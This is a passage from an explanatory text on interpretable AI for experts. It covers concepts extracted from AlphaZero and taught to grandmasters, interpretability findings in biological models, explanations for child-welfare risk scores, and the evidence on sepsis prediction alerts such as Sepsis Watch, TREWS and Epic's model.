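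The researchers can then look for the same concept in other positions. If AlphaZero prefers a line that leads to (5, 1) over one that leads to (2, 4), the preferred line scores higher, 2.5 to 1, and the position is an example of the concept. If it prefers (1, 6) to (3, 0), the preferred line scores lower, 0.5 to 1.5, so this concept does not account for the choice. Schut and colleagues call the matching positions prototypes. The real procedure checks a whole sequence of moves and also uses rejected lines that branch off later.

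With thousands of dimensions and few comparisons, many directions will fit a single position by chance. Even a direction that fits many positions may correlate with AlphaZero's preference without causing it. The team therefore had to filter the candidate directions heavily.

### Teaching another network first

The team looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, so the stronger one would score about 61% of the points in a match between them. AlphaZero had probably learned the concepts found in these positions late in training.

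The researchers next tested whether they could teach a concept to a weaker program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the finished program's choices on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

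The students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved more, even on random positions, than students trained on random positions. So part of what students learned from the prototypes was not specific to the concept, and the same could be true of grandmasters.

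### Removing what people already play

A teachable concept may not be new, so Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and compared the directions in which the activations varied. In the layer with 16,384 activations, they varied in 7,857 independent directions for the human positions and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. This suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something extra, but it did not identify which concepts were new.

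For that, they measured how well each set of directions could reproduce a concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

The *u*ʰ are directions from human games, the *u*ᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and *k* is how many of each the test uses. The weights β and γ bring each combination as close to the concept as possible. A positive score means AlphaZero's directions come closer.

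The concept (0.5, 0) can again serve as an example, this time with one direction from each source. If human games vary mainly along (0.6, 0.8) and AlphaZero's along (0.8, 0.6), the nearest point to the concept on the human line is (0.18, 0.24), at a squared distance of 0.16. The nearest point on AlphaZero's line is (0.32, 0.24), at a squared distance of 0.09. The novelty score is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07, so the concept passes. In the study, a concept had to pass for every value of *k* the team tried, and 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

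The filter tests novelty only by comparing games, so it may label an idea "novel" that grandmasters understand but seldom use in their games. It also relies entirely on AlphaZero's network to represent the human games.

There is some evidence of a gap between human ideas and machine play in another chess program. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. Those layers may use other concepts or hold the same ones in a form that is harder to detect.

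### Four players and 13 concepts

The human experiment had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and gave each player different concepts, 13 in all. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

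| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

(The gain of 6 points for the fourth player is the published figure. It fits 7 out of 16, whereas 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9.)

Together, the players solved 13 puzzles before studying and 24 afterwards. Nearly half the increase came from the first player. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

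Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary by chance, looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

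Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. They chose world champions because they expected that only the strongest players could learn ideas beyond existing human chess knowledge, so there were very few people they could recruit.

### Lessons without words

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, inviting Black to drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out better, whereas the sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

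The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They acknowledge that this description may not capture it fully, and that what the puzzles have in common is not immediately clear. They also graphed how the concept relates to ones that people have named, and found it linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

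The players therefore received positions, the right moves and the continuations that followed, without verbal explanations. This amounts to outcome feedback with worked solutions. It avoids a weakness of the language models' explanations, because AlphaZero's search actually produced the lines, but the players had to work out for themselves why the lines were good.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they could often do so. One explained that a quiet queen move stopped a black knight from reaching a strong square, protected a pawn and prepared an advance on the other side of the board, and called this "not natural". Others described moves as "clever" or "something new", and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

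These are good chess reasons, but they came from the players, not from AlphaZero. Ghassemi and colleagues warned that doctors read their own reasoning into a heatmap, and a grandmaster could do the same with a line of moves. The mistake would do a chess player less harm, since she can test her explanation on other positions and check the moves with a program. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Grace Huckins, who also found signs of explicit understanding in the players' comments but said it was hard to judge how complete that understanding was.

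The scores could have risen simply because the players learned to distrust the first good move and look for a stranger one. In the published examples, AlphaZero rejects the move that most players would choose, and a player might pick up this habit after seeing a dozen such solutions. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players already search for non-obvious ideas and are harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, though the same players missed three-quarters of the puzzles in the first phase. Some of the later puzzles may also have been easier, because four puzzles per concept are too few for random assignment to even out their difficulty.

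A control group could have separated these explanations. The experiment with network students included a control group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the experiment with grandmasters had none. Recruiting more world champions would be difficult, but each player could have served as their own control by studying two concepts and being tested on four. If scores rose mainly on the two they had studied, the players had learned something about those concepts, whereas an equal rise on all four would point to a general habit.

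A chess player could benefit from learning either a rare manoeuvre or a general habit of considering quiet moves, and the habit might help in more games. But the study measured players' agreement with AlphaZero on selected puzzles, not their results in games, and it did not test later whether they remembered what they had learned. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero. Players could then see from its replies why the natural move fails, which a single model solution may not show.

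### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Chess researchers can use AlphaZero to grade the lessons it teaches, but scientists have to test a pattern found inside a model against real-world evidence, because it may be an accident of the training data. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, fears what he calls the "dystopia of future science", in which computers solve problems in ways physicists cannot understand. Newsroom America reports that Krenn thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

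One attempt to learn from a scientific model concerns Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to neuroscience, built Pleiades, a model that analyses human DNA, including the short fragments that circulate in the blood. Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's from these fragments, but it might have been using any of a huge number of signals. In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, reported that it had examined Pleiades's internal workings and identified patterns in the fragments as a new class of biomarker, a measurable sign of the disease. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, the dominant signal was fragment length.

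Goodfire then built a simpler, human-readable classifier around this finding. On an independent group of patients, it generalised better than the kinds of biomarker reported in earlier research. Because the classifier is readable, scientists can test a claim about fragment length without using Pleiades.

The domain experts at Prima Mente built the model and chose the problem. Goodfire explains in its account for customers that they needed a short list of signals to validate specific biomarkers in experiments and work towards regulatory approval. The finding is also biologically plausible. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that fragment patterns reflect how a cell packages its DNA and how the cell died. Prima Mente has also begun longitudinal studies, which follow people over time and could show whether the fragments change before symptoms appear, which matters for early diagnosis.

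Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the claim, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The test on independent patients is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond the original data, but it does not show why the fragments differ or whether a clinic could rely on them. Differences in how laboratories collect and store blood might also affect fragment lengths.

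Other discoveries inside models have held up less well. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, found an internal feature that seemed to mark prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a March 2026 benchmark, tested the feature on other genomes. In some it responded clearly to prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A separate classifier trained on Evo 2's output scored 0.680, so the feature was useful but not a reliable prophage detector.

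A pattern can also be reliable without meaning what researchers hope. To learn which genes control others, some biologists have examined the attention weights of models trained on data from individual cells. These weights indicate how strongly a model connects one gene with another. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that they mainly reflect which genes are active together. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so the weights do not reveal which genes control others.

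*From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes that, in general, interpretability research explains the model, not the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore treats a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses, which should be tested with new data or experiments and, where possible, without the model. In the gene example, a biologist could switch off one gene and measure whether the other changes.

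## Explanations designed with child-protection staff

Staff who screen reports of possible child abuse have only minutes for each case and usually no training in machine learning, so an explanation has to suit the way they already work. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed an explanation with these staff. The staff found it helpful, and their comments showed that much of their confusion came from the model's inputs. But the researchers did not measure whether it improved the staff's decisions, and the best evidence that a risk score protects children comes from a trial that offered no explanations.

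### What screeners needed

American child-protection agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018. For each one, screeners decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or only record the report ("screen out"). They screened in 56%, and investigators found abuse or neglect in about 17% of those cases. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary and distressing investigation.

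A county in Colorado was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20 to help its screeners. The model adds up 461 weighted inputs about the child and family, such as age and past reports. It estimates how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years, so it does not predict abuse directly.

Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 of the county's social workers and supervisors over about a year. They first watched teams decide cases without the model. A team spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it sorting the facts into "risk factors", such as a very young child, and "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life. Three teams then each reviewed seven to nine past cases, this time with the score.

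The researchers found four obstacles. Screeners did not trust the score and tended to ignore it when it contradicted their intuition. They had no good way to resolve such disagreements, although one team reviewed a family's history again because the score was so high. They were unsure what the score meant, and one team said it wished it knew "how we got to the score". They also worried that a number might replace critical thinking.

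### Five designs

The researchers then drew up five kinds of explanation and asked the screeners about each.

| Design | What it displayed | Screeners' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | How much each fact raised or lowered this child's score | Most interesting; they wanted risk and protective factors side by side |
| Sandbox | The score if certain facts were different | Easy to mistake for advice about what would protect the child, but useful to supervisors reviewing decisions |
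| Similar Cases | The history of past cases with similar facts | Likely to encourage bias |
| Factor Importance | Which facts matter most to the model overall | Too much to read during a case, but useful in training |
| Factor Distributions | Typical facts for each score, and how many of those children the agency removed | Too much to read during a case, but useful in training |

The team dropped Similar Cases and tested the other four with 13 screeners, who read real reports with the names changed. The screeners rated Case-Specific Details as helpful in 67 of 73 case reviews (91.8%). They rated Factor Distributions as helpful in 20.5% of reviews, Sandbox in 16.4% and Factor Importance in none.

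These ratings are weak evidence of appropriate reliance. The scores were based on synthetic data, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with. The screeners' most common reason for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view, which is not evidence that either was right. Screeners reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6% of reviews, compared with 46.4% for a group of 12 data and social scientists.

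### Rebuilding the inputs

A weighted sum is a readable model in Rudin's sense, and it still confused the screeners. The contributions in Case-Specific Details are Shapley values. For a weighted sum, if the software treats the inputs as independent, they reduce to

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of input *j*, *x*ⱼ is its value for this child and *x̄*ⱼ is its average over all children. A yes-or-no input counts as 1 or 0. An input can therefore contribute to the score even when its value is "False".

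The model stored a child's age both as a number and as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions. The table shows how a baby's age might have appeared before and after the researchers rebuilt it. The input names are real, but the weights and averages are invented.

| | Input as displayed | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Age of child | 0 | −0.02 × (0 − 8) = +0.16 |
| Before | Child is less than 1 year old | True | 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.72 |
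| Before | Child is between the ages of 1 and 3 | False | 0.3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.06 |
| After | Age of child | Under 1 year | +0.82 |

In the old version, not being a toddler makes the baby appear slightly safer. The calculation does work this way, but no social worker would describe a child like that. Shapley values can be added together, so merging the three lines keeps the total the same and the explanation faithful.

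Other changes were simpler. The screen showed "Child does not have siblings" instead of "Child has siblings: False". It listed the ten largest contributions by default, because many inputs had almost no weight. It also left out the words "positive" and "negative", since a positive contribution meant a worse predicted outcome for the child.

Rewording could not fix one problem with the explanation, which listed two parents' missing dates of birth as strongly lowering the risk. A participant "can't imagine" that this "is protective". The agency may have little information about parents it has seldom dealt with, in which case a low score reflects that lack of information. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the qualities an input needs: it should be readable (free of unfamiliar codes), human-worded (phrased as its users would phrase it),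 understandable (about something real that users can reason about) and meaningful (plausibly connected to the outcome). The missing birth dates were understandable but not meaningful.

Developers who find such an input can investigate it or retrain the model without it. If they only hide it from the explanation, the explanation will look more sensible but be less faithful to the model. Screeners were also puzzled that the model used facts about food aid. These facts are still worth showing, because a score that depends on signs of poverty may treat poor families unfairly.

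### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Deliberately showing staff wrong scores in real abuse cases to see whether they notice would be unethical, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created such a test by accident. Since August 2016, call screeners there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. When a child's predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the tool flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval to screen it out. For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so some displayed scores were too high or too low, usually only slightly.

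De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Once staff had the tool, they screened in 71% of cases that deserved a flag, up from 58%, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, so they had not simply ignored it.

Staff also overrode some of the tool's errors. They screened in 57% of the cases flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the agency offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others.

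A "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced from the right inputs, and it can still be wrong about a child. Staff may also have had good reasons to investigate some of the families the tool flagged by mistake.

Besides the tool's output, the staff had the caller's account and access to the county's own records, which held the true history even when the tool had read zeros. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well.

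The tool displayed no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think one could have either helped or harmed staff's decisions. A line such as "no past reports" would have contradicted the records and might have exposed the fault, but a tidy summary might have persuaded staff that they did not need to open the records. In a fuller follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) confirmed that staff corrected many errors. They also found that staff tended to over-rely slightly on the tool where screening out required a supervisor's approval.

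### Guessing how the score works

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The county publishes a lot about the tool online, but its administrators told staff little about it because they feared staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

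Staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored reports. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, discussed surprising results with each other, and ran the same report with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their guesses were often accurate, but some of their beliefs about the tool were wrong. They thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score, but extra children lowered it. Many thought that welfare records counted, though the county had removed them from the model in 2018. One screener said that the allegations made no difference, but the score rose when the screener added new ones.

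These beliefs affected decisions. Staff discounted a high score if they thought it came from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other. In one case, they overrode a score that seemed to be high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. This was reasonable given what they knew about the family, but they could only guess why the score was high. The betting games taught them to predict the tool's output, which did not necessarily help them tell when it was right.

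Some staff relied on the tool because of pressure that an explanation of its score would not have removed. An analytics team reviewed how often staff overrode the tool, and some staff said they sometimes followed it against their own judgment to avoid criticism. The researchers watched one screener change a recommendation to "screen in" because the score was high, though still below the level that triggers a flag.

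Staff looked for immediate danger, while the model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Several staff wanted to see the main reasons for each score, and one suggested listing the top three, but others rejected screening by long-term risk altogether.

### A trial without explanations

These tools have spread unevenly since then. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reported that its tool was still in use after eight years. Oregon stopped using a similar tool and California abandoned its plans for one, both amid concerns about racial bias.

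The evidence on race depends on the comparison. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that Allegheny's workers produced smaller disparities than the tool would have produced alone. Studies that compare decisions made with the tool to those made before it disagree. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in disparities, while Rittenhouse's team, in a paper accepted in May 2026, found that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and White children in both screening and removal from home. The first comparison supports keeping people in charge, but only the second can show whether adopting the tool reduced or increased disparities.

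The best evidence on children's safety comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. The tool came from the group of Rhema Vaithianathan, who had also worked on Sibyl. Between November 2020 and March 2022, screening teams could see scores only for a random selection of families.

Children in families with available scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That result is only just statistically significant, and several of the separate reductions were significant only among children reported in the first year.

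Staff knew what the model predicted and which facts it used, but nobody told them why a particular score was high or low. They did not follow the scores mechanically. Investigations did not increase for children with high scores, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone. The researchers could not test this directly because the law did not allow an algorithm to decide.

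The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. The algorithm summarised the family's history but could not read the new report. Teams with the score wrote more about changes in the family's circumstances, perhaps because they spent less effort searching old records. Under Kong and colleagues' model of double counting, this division of evidence is favourable because the staff had the most important new information and the algorithm did not.

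Other agencies may see less benefit. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to history and lacked context.

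### A procedure for working with experts

The studies suggest an order of work for designing explanations with the people who will use them.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they contribute | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the work | Frontline staff, supervisors, researchers | How staff decide, how long they have, what they can already see | Staff recognise the description |
| Choose the prediction and inputs | Staff, managers, developers, affected families | The purpose of the decision, the meaning of records and their likely errors | Staff can say what the score predicts, and the inputs make sense to them |
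| Draft explanations | Staff, developers, interface designers | Familiar wording and a faithful account of the model | Staff can predict how the score changes |
| Test on past cases | Staff who did not design it, independent evaluators | Decisions on cases with known outcomes, including planted errors | Staff follow right scores and overrule wrong ones |
| Run a field trial | The agency, independent evaluators | Random access to the explanation | Less harm to children and fewer needless investigations, in every group |
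| Use and revise | All staff, trainers, auditors, families | Reports of errors and changed conditions | The agency answers reports and fixes faults |

Sibyl covered the observation and the drafting well. However, the model already existed, so screeners could ask for better wording but had little say over what it predicted or which facts it used.

Arnaboldi and Brusasco, in *Searching XAI collaborating with manager*, describe a project in which staff had more influence. A public agency wanted help choosing which employers to inspect, and the developers met its staff almost weekly. When the staff tried the first version, they realised that some of their early suggestions had been wrong. The model grouped industries too broadly and picked out companies that were not risky. The developers then built a second version that compared companies within the same industry. The experts could see the mistake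 only after using a working system, which is a good reason to consult them more than once. The agency's privacy expert preferred to keep a distance from the design and check that it followed the rules. The study covers only the design stage, so it does not show whether inspections improved.

Simkute's doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), also starts with a study of collaboration, in this case between scientists and software developers. Simkute concluded that experts need support and training before explanations can help them, and then proposed matching an explanation's design to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. This fits the findings on Sibyl, where screeners wanted a short list during a case and thought the fuller designs were better suited to training.

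Simkute gives more attention than Zytek and colleagues to what happens afterwards. She argues that explanations should keep teaching people about the AI and their own field, because newer staff may know more about computers while older staff know more about the work. This is relevant to De-Arteaga's worry about screeners who have never worked without a score. Her framework is conceptual. Simkute built it from earlier research and workshops with interface designers, and its worked examples from journalism are speculative.

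### Disagreement, token consultation and absent families

Experts disagree with each other. Some Colorado screeners wanted to see similar past cases, while others thought there would be no time to read them. Allegheny's staff disagreed about whether long-term risk should count. No interface can settle that question, because it concerns the agency's purpose, so managers have to decide it and give their reasons. A different group of screeners might have chosen a different design, just as other doctors might have removed different curves from the intensive-care model in Münster.

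Case-Specific Details, the most popular explanation, may not improve decisions. A trial could test this by giving some teams the score alone and others the score with the explanation, but it would have to be large. Grimon and Mills needed 4,681 children to detect the effect of the score itself, and barely did. If the explanation added half as much benefit, a trial would need about four times as many children, nearly 19,000, to detect it equally clearly. Haag's pooled results suggest that the extra benefit could be even smaller. A cheaper first step would be to plant errors in past cases. Researchers could set a family's history to zero, as the Allegheny fault did, and count how many screeners notice with and without the explanation.

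Participation can also be a formality. Allegheny's tool gave staff a box for comments when they overrode a flag, but some stopped commenting because, they said, the replies only explained why the score had been right. Consultation of any kind was rare at the time of *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020), which found only one study that had engaged with child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs. A simple way to test whether participation is real is to ask what it changed. In Sibyl, the screeners' objections led to the removal of one design and the rewording of another's inputs.

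Families took no part in designing Sibyl, although the decisions affect them most. They know things that staff may not know and the records may not contain, for example that a father has moved away or that an old report was malicious. Kawakami and colleagues cite earlier workshops with affected communities, so families can be consulted during design, whatever rights to an explanation the law gives them later. Consulting them during screening is much harder. Grimon and Mills note that families often never learn about reports that staff screen out.

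## Sepsis alerts trusted without an explanation

The Colorado teams in Grimon and Mills's trial made good use of a risk score although nobody explained individual scores to them. Hospital staff who use sepsis alerts are in the same position, with less time to think. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it is the leading cause of death among inpatients in the United States. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 1.7 million sepsis hospitalisations a year among American adults, and studies that link each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

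Early sepsis is easy to confuse with other illnesses, and no single test is conclusive. Medical bodies define it differently, and experts who review the same records often disagree about who had it. An alert that comes a few hours before staff suspect sepsis could save lives, but staff learn to ignore one that goes off too often.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina had previously used an alert of the second kind. It popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues helped to build its replacement, Sepsis Watch, which they describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). The model is a recurrent neural network, a kind of deep network that processes measurements in sequence, so it can track changes in a patient's pulse or blood results. Its users cannot tell how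 it gets from these measurements to a score.

The hospital fitted the model into a routine with fixed roles:

1. Every hour, the model gives each adult patient in the emergency department a new risk score.
2. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checks an iPad, which shows high-risk patients in red and patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis in black.
3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor in charge of each of these patients.
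4. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The nurse may not make that diagnosis alone.
5. If the doctor decides to treat, the nurse uses the app to check that staff complete every step.

The last step mattered because the hospital's clinicians believed that most failures came from poor follow-up, not from missed diagnoses. Any benefit from Sepsis Watch could therefore have come as much from the checklist and the phone calls as from the model. The model's alerts were also often wrong, since only 20% of the patients it marked as high-risk (those with scores above 60%) had sepsis.

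Sendak and colleagues made no deliberate effort to explain the scores. Regulations promote the same treatment whatever the cause of the sepsis, so a reason for the score would seldom have changed what the doctor did. They also compare the model to a laboratory test, since doctors know how often a blood test is wrong but many have little idea how the laboratory produces the result. Finally, they ask what an explanation could consist of when medicine does not fully understand sepsis. This reason is less convincing, because a developer can report which measurements raised a score without knowing what causes the disease.

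In place of explanations, the team offered evidence that the model worked at Duke. They trained it on the hospital's own records, compared it with other methods and ran it silently for three months while four clinicians who had helped design it tried it out. They showed staff cases it had caught and cases it had missed. An outside board oversaw safety. The team also set targets in advance and discussed switching the system off if it missed them.

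Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, laid out like a drug label. It lists the model's AUC as 0.88 on held-back records and 0.94 on later emergency visits. It warns against using the model in intensive care, where nobody had tested it, and against treating a high score as a diagnosis. It also states that the model gives no rationale for its scores.

The doctors still got reasons, but from the nurses. Before phoning a doctor, nurses began reading through the patient's record so they could answer questions, a step the designers had not planned. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output does not, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work. They add that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. Sendak and colleagues developed the system themselves, and they did not yet report its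 effect on patients because their evaluation was still under way.

### The TREWS mortality figures

Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has better evidence on survival. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* reports that Roy Adams and colleagues followed its use in five hospitals for two years. They compared patients with sepsis whose alert a doctor or other provider confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of about 14% and 18%, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

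*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may respond faster when a ward is quiet or when the signs of sepsis are plain, and patients may do better in either case, with or without an alert. Adjustment can remove only differences the records capture. The comparison also leaves out patients treated without TREWS, so it estimates the benefit of responding quickly to an alert, not the benefit of having the system.

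### What clinicians trusted about TREWS

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, whereas users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45%. The clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

The team interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals to find out why people used the system. None fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS. Some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. The interviewees did not expect an explanation of its logic to change their decision about a patient, and one doctor said that knowing it was a machine-learning tool that "does data mining" would be "more than enough".

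The clinicians based their trust on watching the system handle different patients, on recommendations from a colleague or head of department, and on studies of its accuracy. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies were similar to the doctor's own. The clinicians also valued being able to question the developers and have the alerts adjusted, which was a limited form of the collaboration that Sibyl's designers practised.

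TREWS did offer a partial explanation. Its screen listed the measurements the model had used and put stars beside the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaced each value with the average for all patients and measured how much the predicted risk changed, much as occlusion covers one patch of a picture at a time. Clinicians had little time to look at such features. The interviews therefore suggest that busy staff can do without this explanation, but they can't show how staff would have behaved without it.

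The developers had also made the alerts easy to check. At the clinicians' request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor at the bedside would have something to confirm or rule out. Clinicians were asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, and they mentioned clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

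The interviewees had all used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, which probably left out the system's harshest critics. Some clinicians elsewhere do want to understand the system they use. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review, lists lack of transparency among the reasons professionals gave for distrusting sepsis alerts, along with false alarms and complexity. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that trust depends on how understandable a system seems as well as how accurate.

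### Epic's model before and after an outside test

This kind of trust is justified only if the model has been well tested. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported much better results. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the model missed two-thirds of the cases, rarely found any that staff had not noticed, and often raised false alarms.

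Part of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but billing codes are too imprecise to mean much to a hospital or a patient.

The model's alerts may also have reflected what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection. The 2026 commentary cites a test in which the model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. That figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

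This first version was a logistic regression, the type of model the pneumonia team had chosen for its visible weights. Visible weights did not protect hospitals that installed the model without testing it. But an auditor who saw antibiotics among the inputs would have had good reason to ask how early the warnings came, which supports using explanations to find faults before a system reaches patients.

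In 2022 Epic released a second version. It uses a large collection of decision trees, which is harder to interpret, and Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Each hospital can also train it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table shows the new version's results when each site sets the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

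| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases too early for a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

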